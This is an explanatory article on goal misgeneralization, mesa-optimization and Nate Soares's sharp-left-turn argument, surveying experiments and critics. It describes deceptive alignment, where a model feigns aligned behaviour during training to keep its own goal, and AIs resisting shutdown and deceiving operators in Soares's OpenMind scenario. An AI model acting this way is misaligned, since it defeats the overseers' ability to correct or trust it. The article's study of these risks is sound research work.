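# How competence and goals come apart in trained AI systems: goal misgeneralization and the sharp left turn

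## Why might a trained system learn a goal other than the one it was trained on?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend, even though all the feedback it received in training was correct. It is a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want. A theoretical paper of 2019 described how such failures could arise, and researchers soon produced them in experiments. In 2022 the researcher Nate Soares made the stronger prediction that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He called this the sharp left turn. Discussions of the subject often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that competence and goals can diverge, that they often do, and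 that the gap will widen as systems become more capable.

The first claim resembles an older one from philosophy. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. There could therefore be a brilliant planner whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motivations, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

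The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute because it claims only that certain minds are possible. Bostrom argues that even if objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a system could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. But the thesis gives no probability that a particular training method will produce a particular mind, so which goals training produces is an empirical question. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

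Designers choose a score and a learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters to raise that score, but they don't write a goal into the network directly. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number the agent receives for the results of its actions. Training shapes the network into a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Many policies can earn a high reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The difference may appear only under distribution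 shift, when the system meets situations unlike those it trained on.

### The 2019 framework

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens if training produces a network that itself runs a search. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap.

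A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion, the loss or reward, the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is a proposed opposite of *meta*), and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever produced good results in training. The behavioral objective is the goal that a system's behavior appears to serve, whatever happens inside the system. Even an object that runs no search, such as a bottle cap, has a trivial behavioral objective.

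"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses these terms to split the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what the designers want. When it doesn't, a system can score well on a flawed reward without doing what they intended, which researchers call specification gaming. Inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, and robustly aligned if they agree across situations.

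"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates pseudo-alignment with an agent trained in mazes. The agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training happen to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn exactly the same reward, so the reward cannot favor one goal over the other. Suppose the agent is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It may go to the blue doors, as intended. It may wander and reach nothing, which is capability misgeneralization, a loss of competence. Or it may navigate skillfully to a red object, in which case its ability to navigate has generalized but the intended objective has not.

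Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of the trials they counted, following color rather than shape, although the training data was consistent with either preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, then trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They traced the behavior to agents detecting the goal through one particular color channel, an arbitrary choice, and found that repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the preference.

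A wrong objective can fit the training data, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that it often will. When the training environment doesn't provide enough information to distinguish between many objectives, most of the candidates are wrong. Even an informative environment may not help, because training selects a network for its outputs. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values lamplight will press equally often. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training doesn't favor either agent because they behave identically.

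A proxy is something that goes together with the intended goal in training but can separate from it later. It may also be simpler to represent and take less computation to use. An agent that values the proxy directly doesn't have to work out at every step how its actions affect the intended goal, much as people enjoy food without calculating its effect on their descendants. These arguments describe tendencies, and the authors acknowledge that no complete theory of pseudo-alignment exists. One remedy they discuss is to make the training situations so varied that every simpler goal fails in some of them. They estimate that ruling out all the simpler goals becomes exponentially harder as the intended goal grows more complex.

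### Why varied tasks may favor learned search

All this matters for mesa-optimizers only if training produces them. A network could instead be a large collection of rules of thumb, and for tic-tac-toe that would be enough. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that varied environments push the other way, because a search can work out a fresh answer for a case that no stored rule covers. They sketch the argument in a small model:

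x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x)) / N + x]

The model measures optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies. N is the number of task types, each of which needs its own policy. P is the total optimization power of training, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network contributes x bits through its own search each time it meets a task, and f(x) is the optimization power needed to build a network capable of that much search. Training uses the remaining power, P − f(x), to tune rules of thumb, and must divide it among all N task types, whereas the network can apply all x bits of search to the task it faces. The bracket is therefore the total power available per task, and x* is the amount of search that maximizes it, provided that f(x) does not exceed P.

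Take, for illustration, a cost of f(x) = 100x, so that each bit of search costs 100 bits of training. The bracket becomes P/N + (1 − 100/N)x. At N = 10 every bit of search lowers the total by 9, and the best choice is none at all. At N = 1,000 every bit adds 0.9, and the best choice is as much search as training can afford. With P = 10,000, the most it can afford is x = 100:

| Task types | Power per task with no search | Power per task with maximum search |
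|---|---|---|
| N = 10 | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| N = 1,000 | 10 bits | 100 bits |

The switch comes at N = 100, and it is abrupt only because each bit of search requires the same amount of training. If each further bit requires more training than the last, the best x is the point at which one more bit requires N bits of training, and the amount of search grows gradually with variety.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It gives each type of task a completely distinct policy, though real tasks overlap. The value of N is vague, since it depends on how finely one divides up the environment. The model also assumes that a search is equally hard to build whatever the value of N, which can be only approximately true, and a network's limited computing power limits x. Nor does the model address whether training can produce a search algorithm. Gradient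 descent, the usual learning algorithm, improves a network in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may bring no improvement at all.

The most worrying possibility in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer whose objective differed from the base objective would model the training process and act as though it shared the base objective. It would do this to prevent training from changing its own objective, so that it could pursue that objective later, when it was free to do so.

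### Planning inside trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also thought it would be hard to recognize with the interpretability methods of the time, which researchers use to study what networks compute internally. Those methods have since improved enough to give a partial answer about whether trained networks do it.

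The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Its designers gave it neither a planning procedure nor an explicit model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations, and saw routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one, which suggests that it evaluates plans, though this evidence consists of examples. They tested the influence of plans on action more firmly, by editing the activations to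 impose a longer route than the agent would normally take. Depending on the layer, the edits succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of attempts to change the agent's own route and 56 to 81 percent of attempts to change a box's route. Edits based on random probes succeeded about a third of the time at best.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found an internal plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described much of how this planning works. Certain channels store, for each square, the direction in which a box or the agent will move, and learned weights extend these paths square by square. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and prunes it. When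 two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the network they studied is one. The network does seem to perform search, as the 2019 definition requires. Whether it also has an explicitly represented objective, the definition's other requirement, is more debatable. Its path channels behave somewhat like a record of how good each move is, but they do not encode the length of a path, even though the training reward deducts 0.1 for every step. The network still tends to take short routes, because a shorter path connects box and target sooner and is therefore chosen over longer ones. Part of what the network "prefers" thus comes from the timing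 of its search and is not represented by any score. This is a real but harmless difference between the reward and what the network learned.

Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that a network able to play chess well by itself would need to learn something like a tree search. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally pairs its network with a hand-written search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. In difficult puzzles that the network solves, a probe could predict the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, and disturbing the activations on that move's destination square sharply reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior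 of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it looks up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though the behavior varies greatly with the position. Leela's network was trained with more help than the Sokoban network, since its training target was the output of a hand-written search.

Even so, the search does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers find the winning move but its final output is a different, usually quieter one. Look-ahead works normally in these positions. Steering the activations away from safe play recovered 71.7 percent of the solutions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the right move, so the training target was not the cause.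 Positions like these had probably never come up in training, and a preference for safe moves that suits ordinary games carried over to them. In the 2019 account, a mesa-optimizer's behavior follows from its mesa-objective, but Leela's look-ahead is one of several influences on its behavior. Finding a search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

The evidence of internal planning is weaker for language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports tests of five Qwen-3 models on sentences where an upcoming word, such as "accountant", determines whether "a" or "an" must come first. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Even the large models did not plan backward from the rhyme when writing verse, although the experimenters could induce some backward planning in prose. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning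 in Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, improvises on a rhyming task where earlier researchers had found planning in Anthropic's Claude. Representing an upcoming word in advance is very different from searching over plans for a goal. These tests also don't cover planning that a model writes down as it reasons. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

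*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of the world and judges its plans with a learned model of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make the outcome worse, because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralization does not require a mesa-optimizer, however. Shah and colleagues define it by a model's capabilities and the goal its behavior fits, and they state that the model need not represent a goal internally. The agent in the red-door maze might simply have learned to turn toward red, with no search or internal objective, and it would still walk past every blue door.

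## What did the experiments on goal misgeneralization find?

Goal misgeneralization shows in behavior, so experimenters need a way to distinguish a system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal from one that is incompetent. Two research groups have proposed definitions that make this distinction.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions a policy goes through in a new environment. Under one explanation, τ comes from an agent that acts to reach some goal R. Under the other, it comes from a device, a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. Averaging over all candidate goals and all candidate rules, each with a prior weight η, gives two likelihoods:

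p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its trajectories.

Langosco and colleagues tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. An agent could have any accessible square as its goal, while a device could react only to the kind of square directly in front of it. They did not train a network for this test. They scripted four kinds of path and calculated −log p for each, so a smaller number means a better explanation:

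| Scripted path | Agent, −log p | Device, −log p | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Intended generalization | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The goal misgeneralization paths run straight from a random starting square to the place where the goal used to be. The agent model explains these paths millions of times better than the device model. The capability failure paths imitate a policy that has memorized a single route and wanders at random unless it happens to cross that route. Neither model explains the wandering well, but the device model fits slightly better.

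The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals. Langosco and colleagues therefore inferred the goals of their trained networks from how the agents behaved.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, not only reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a new prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in a new setting, but its behavior fits a different goal instead. Langosco and colleagues do not require this capability. For example, an agent that never learned to open doors might walk purposefully to its usual corner when the coin is behind a door. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization,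 while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the agent could not have fetched the coin anyway.

One of their examples is a flight-booking assistant that doesn't use a neural network. It learns the preferences of a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are (−1, −5, −3). In both of her past choices, she paid more for a nonstop flight. The weights (1, −5, 2) explain those choices as well as the true weights do, but an assistant that learns them will book expensive night flights.

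Both groups distinguish these failures from specification gaming, where a system scores well on a flawed reward. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were correct, but no better at being correct. A system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on, so correcting the reward would not help. Training lacked enough situations in which the intended goal and the learned goal call for different actions.

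### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates many different levels so that agents cannot succeed by memorizing a few. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

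The coin had some influence on the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no such effect, since their agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

"Go to the end" could mean "move right" or "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent walk through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, and kept moving right. The agent had trained with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible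 difference to its estimates. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same correct reward, so even a critic with the right values would not guarantee an actor with the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze game, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, so the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

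In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that an agent had learned to seek the cheese as well as the top right corner, and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71 percent of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close by. Eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the cheese's position, and changing a single activation in one of them could often send the agent to a place the experimenters chose.

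The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line is a case of goal misgeneralization only if its designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still chose the gem over a red line, though many chose a green line over the gem.

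In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy is a means that the agent comes to treat as an end. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it makes sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

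### Monsters, a bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure under other conditions. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. One group of agents trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present, and then played games of 200 steps.

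After the first 25 steps, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, so their own success caused the distribution shift. They kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Their behavior lay between the wrong goal of always preferring shields and the right one of preferring them only when monsters are around. These goals could be told apart from the training data, because apples brought points and shields never did, but an agent that overvalued shields lost few points in 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step games met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

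Tree Gridworld shows a similar effect in an agent that never stops learning. The agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few remain. While it was still bad at chopping, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skillful, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping.

In one experiment, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training it often had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It did far worse than a policy that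 moves at random. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This failure, an example of capability misgeneralization, reduced its reward much less than following the anti-expert did.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that neither group defines how low a score must be to count as bad. They propose comparing a system's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the CoinRun agent is at worst useless, since it can't score below zero, but the agent that follows the anti-expert is worse than no agent.

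Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, showed goal misgeneralization without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer first asks for the value of each variable. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it asked a needless question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and answered 8 only after the user had replied. The prompt's instructions covered expressions with "zero or more" unknowns, so they stated the intended task even though the examples did not cover it. "Ask at least one question" counts as a goal under the definition only because it describes what Gopher did, and copying the format of the examples would produce the same behavior.

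Shah and colleagues describe InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human ratings, as only a possible example of goal misgeneralization. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although its designers wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. Perhaps it had trained mainly on innocent questions, where an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred informative answers to harmful questions too. If so, the feedback was at fault, and this is not goal misgeneralization. We can't tell which explanation is right from the model's answer alone, because we would also need to know which answers the raters rewarded.

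### Remedies

More varied training often reduces goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with the coin somewhere in its last fifth. But it is hard to know what to vary, because countless features of the world stay fixed throughout any training and designers can't anticipate which of them will change. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user and her friends, and that keeps booking them when she would rather meet by video.

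Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to make training find the revealing situations automatically. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes return (the total reward from a level), averaged over a fixed mix of training levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 level out of 100. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that if the share of revealing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average, some policy within that shortfall will pursue the proxy after deployment and do badly by the true goal. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely this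 is, which depends on inductive bias.

Their alternative uses regret, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. An adversary picks the mix of levels in which the agent has the highest regret, and the agent learns to minimize this worst-case regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps giving it mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. A policy that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under any mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is still correct in the rare ones.

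In tests on three small grid games, ordinary training misgeneralized in two until about 10 percent of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the third, about 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game. In the game with cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1 percent, where ordinary training still failed. The best method created new levels by editing existing ones and used the highest achievable score in each level. It generalized correctly in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

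Outside such simple games, the highest achievable score is usually unknown, so a practical method has to estimate it, for example from the best result so far. That estimate failed in the keys-and-chests game, where an agent seldom does well by luck when chests are scarce. The level-editing method did worse there than ordinary training. The methods also performed poorly when levels that reveal the wrong goal were very rare. An adversary that can only replay levels from the training mix can't find levels missing from it, though editing can help if the edits can create them.

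Other researchers have tried outside supervision. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed a maze agent's runs to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In 80 percent of queries, the model identified that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences between runs in mazes with randomly placed cheese, and used it for the last third of the agent's training. This improved generalization in seven of ten settings, but not when the cheese had always been in exactly the same corner. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved its performance, but with methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after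 it had already made mistakes, perhaps because an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without showing any sign of trouble.

### Do designed failures tell us how common the problem is?

Researchers designed most of these examples to produce the failure. They chose a training environment in which a proxy matched the intended goal, then changed the feature that separates the two. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their examples therefore provide little evidence about how likely the failure is in practice.

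Researchers did not design all of the examples. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) note that the agent that follows the anti-expert came from earlier work on a different question, but the failure appeared only because someone tested the agent with a deliberately bad partner. Medical image classifiers provide more natural examples. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and another predicted pneumonia partly from which hospital had taken the X-ray. Shah and colleagues count these as goal misgeneralization, although "detect rulers" is a goal only in a weak sense.

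The objection does not affect the claim that competence and goals can diverge, since one clear case is enough to show that. It does undermine any attempt to estimate from these experiments how often they diverge, which would require a sample of ordinary training runs, including those that generalized as intended. Langosco and colleagues argue that the preconditions are common, since most real problems need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But they add that these preconditions don't guarantee that a model will learn the proxy, which depends mostly on inductive bias. Chance also matters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the random seed, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a handful of training runs would probably not have produced such an agent.

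Shah and colleagues suggested measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause this failure when they change, and how the failure varies with scale. The closest work so far, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), studied which goals agents carry into new situations. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colors, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were coherent enough that scoring the objects based on some of those choices predicted which object it would favor in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced choices more than color, the reverse of what the yellow gem experiment had suggested, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second.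 A simple model of how training shapes preferences, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the choices of agents with two. An agent's eventual goal is therefore partly predictable from its training history, at least in small mazes with one network design and a single training run for each history.

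## Why did Nate Soares expect capabilities to generalize further than alignment, and what do his critics answer?

The agents in these experiments had narrow skills, so pursuing an unintended goal usually did no more harm than losing a game. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Soares, now president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered an AI whose skills extend to almost everything. He expects that some team will eventually build a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He thinks it probably won't need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without evolving for rocket engineering. He predicts that at that point its alignment will turn out to have been shallow.

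### The argument

Soares offers a sketch rather than a proof. It has four steps:

1. Many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logic underlies these lessons, much as arithmetic underlies countless facts about sharing out apples. Good thinking is therefore an attractor, a place where training tends to end up from many starting points.
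2. What the system uses its thinking for is a free parameter. Good thinking serves almost any goal, and nothing of similar strength pulls the goal toward what the designers want.
3. Almost any goal gives a system instrumental reasons to keep running, since it can achieve little once someone has switched it off. As the system reasons better, these reasons wear down trained restraints such as accepting shutdown.
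4. When capabilities begin to generalize very far, the alignment that designers observed earlier will therefore fail to generalize with them, unless someone has solved the problem first.

Soares's example is a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because wishful thinking is a handicap whatever one wants, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

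Soares considers recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves its own design, a possible route to much greater capabilities but not a necessary one. Humans far outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He also thinks alignment is possible, and calls it a normal scientific problem that almost nobody is working on.

The argument depends on a difference in feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in 2022 that "reality hits back" against wrong beliefs but not against goals that match the training objective only on the cases tested. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives an example. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When it uses the rule to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the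 error to the rule and drop it. Now suppose the model has learned to value a mixture of being nice and making people dependent on it, because human raters rewarded both. It may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has, and no failed simulation will reveal a mistake. The raters' feedback was flawed in this case, but a proxy learned from correct feedback would persist for the same reason.

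The same essay adds that sloppy training harms goals more than skills. If engineers accidentally train a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, it still learns something useful, but a small error in what they reward can select for the wrong values. Skills don't always carry over to new situations, though. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Soares's claim concerns systems general enough to recover from such surprises.

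In a follow-up post, Soares considers an objection that he attributes to the researcher Vivek Hebbar, though he warns that he may be misstating it. The objection is that every training update that makes a system more skillful also teaches it something about what its trainers want, so with a correct training objective, they could simply train it until it was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that he expects many of the new capabilities to come from somewhere other than training, much as modern humans owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than genes. Alignment therefore has a chance to keep up if new capabilities come from training that also rewards the intended goal.

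Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, describe how an AI's abilities could grow outside training, for example if it wrote documents to itself and accumulated knowledge until it crossed some critical point. They divide the prediction into three claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition, and humans will be unable to prevent the transition or align the system in time. They treat two further claims as optional: that capabilities will generalize in all domains at once, and that they will do so abruptly. Under this definition the turn could be slow, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

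### Evolution as evidence

Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives who share them. Our ancestors couldn't reason about fitness, but they ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, which served fitness well in their environment. Humans who could reason about fitness invented contraception instead of adopting fitness as their goal, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. Soares notes that many clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to make their desires more faithful to natural selection.

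Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that the human leap had a cause specific to evolution. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and natural selection changes the genome only slightly in each generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Pope assumes, as a rough guess, that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers don't lose learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run, and each update changes the network directly.

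Pope also rejects the analogy as evidence about goals. He argues that each person's brain learns afresh from the surroundings where they grow up. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two systems trained on different data than like one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and that then met a distribution shift in the modern one.

If Pope is right, evolution gives little reason to expect either a sudden leap in capabilities or a severe failure of goals to generalize. His reply also weakens Soares's answer to Hebbar, which used culture as its model for abilities gained outside training. But it doesn't refute the claim that good thinking has an attractor and good goals do not, because that claim is based on the feedback that beliefs and goals receive, and evolution is only an illustration of it.

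Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects alignment techniques to keep working. He listed eight such techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. But most of those advances made training or computation more efficient, and Soares predicts a much larger change.

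Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and AI training differ deeply, but they don't find this reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the results of natural selection had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, which could not hold a complete guide to lying. Making people really care about their friends was a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so such shortcuts are less necessary, and an AI could learn to imitate friendliness without being friendly. This may be true, and it gives a reason to doubt that training will produce human-like goals, but it doesn't support the separate claim that capabilities will leap.

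### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge (2024) defends the reverse of Soares's thesis in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He starts from reward models, which are trained to score an AI's outputs during its training. They are often a small network, or even a single layer, attached to a large model, and they work well without much effort. Language models also judge ethical situations about as well as people do, since human writing often discusses values. More generally, Millidge argues, judging is easier than doing. For example, checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can bring it about. A judge that is unsure can also be cautious and assume that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, whereas an agent that has to achieve something must handle uncertainty correctly.

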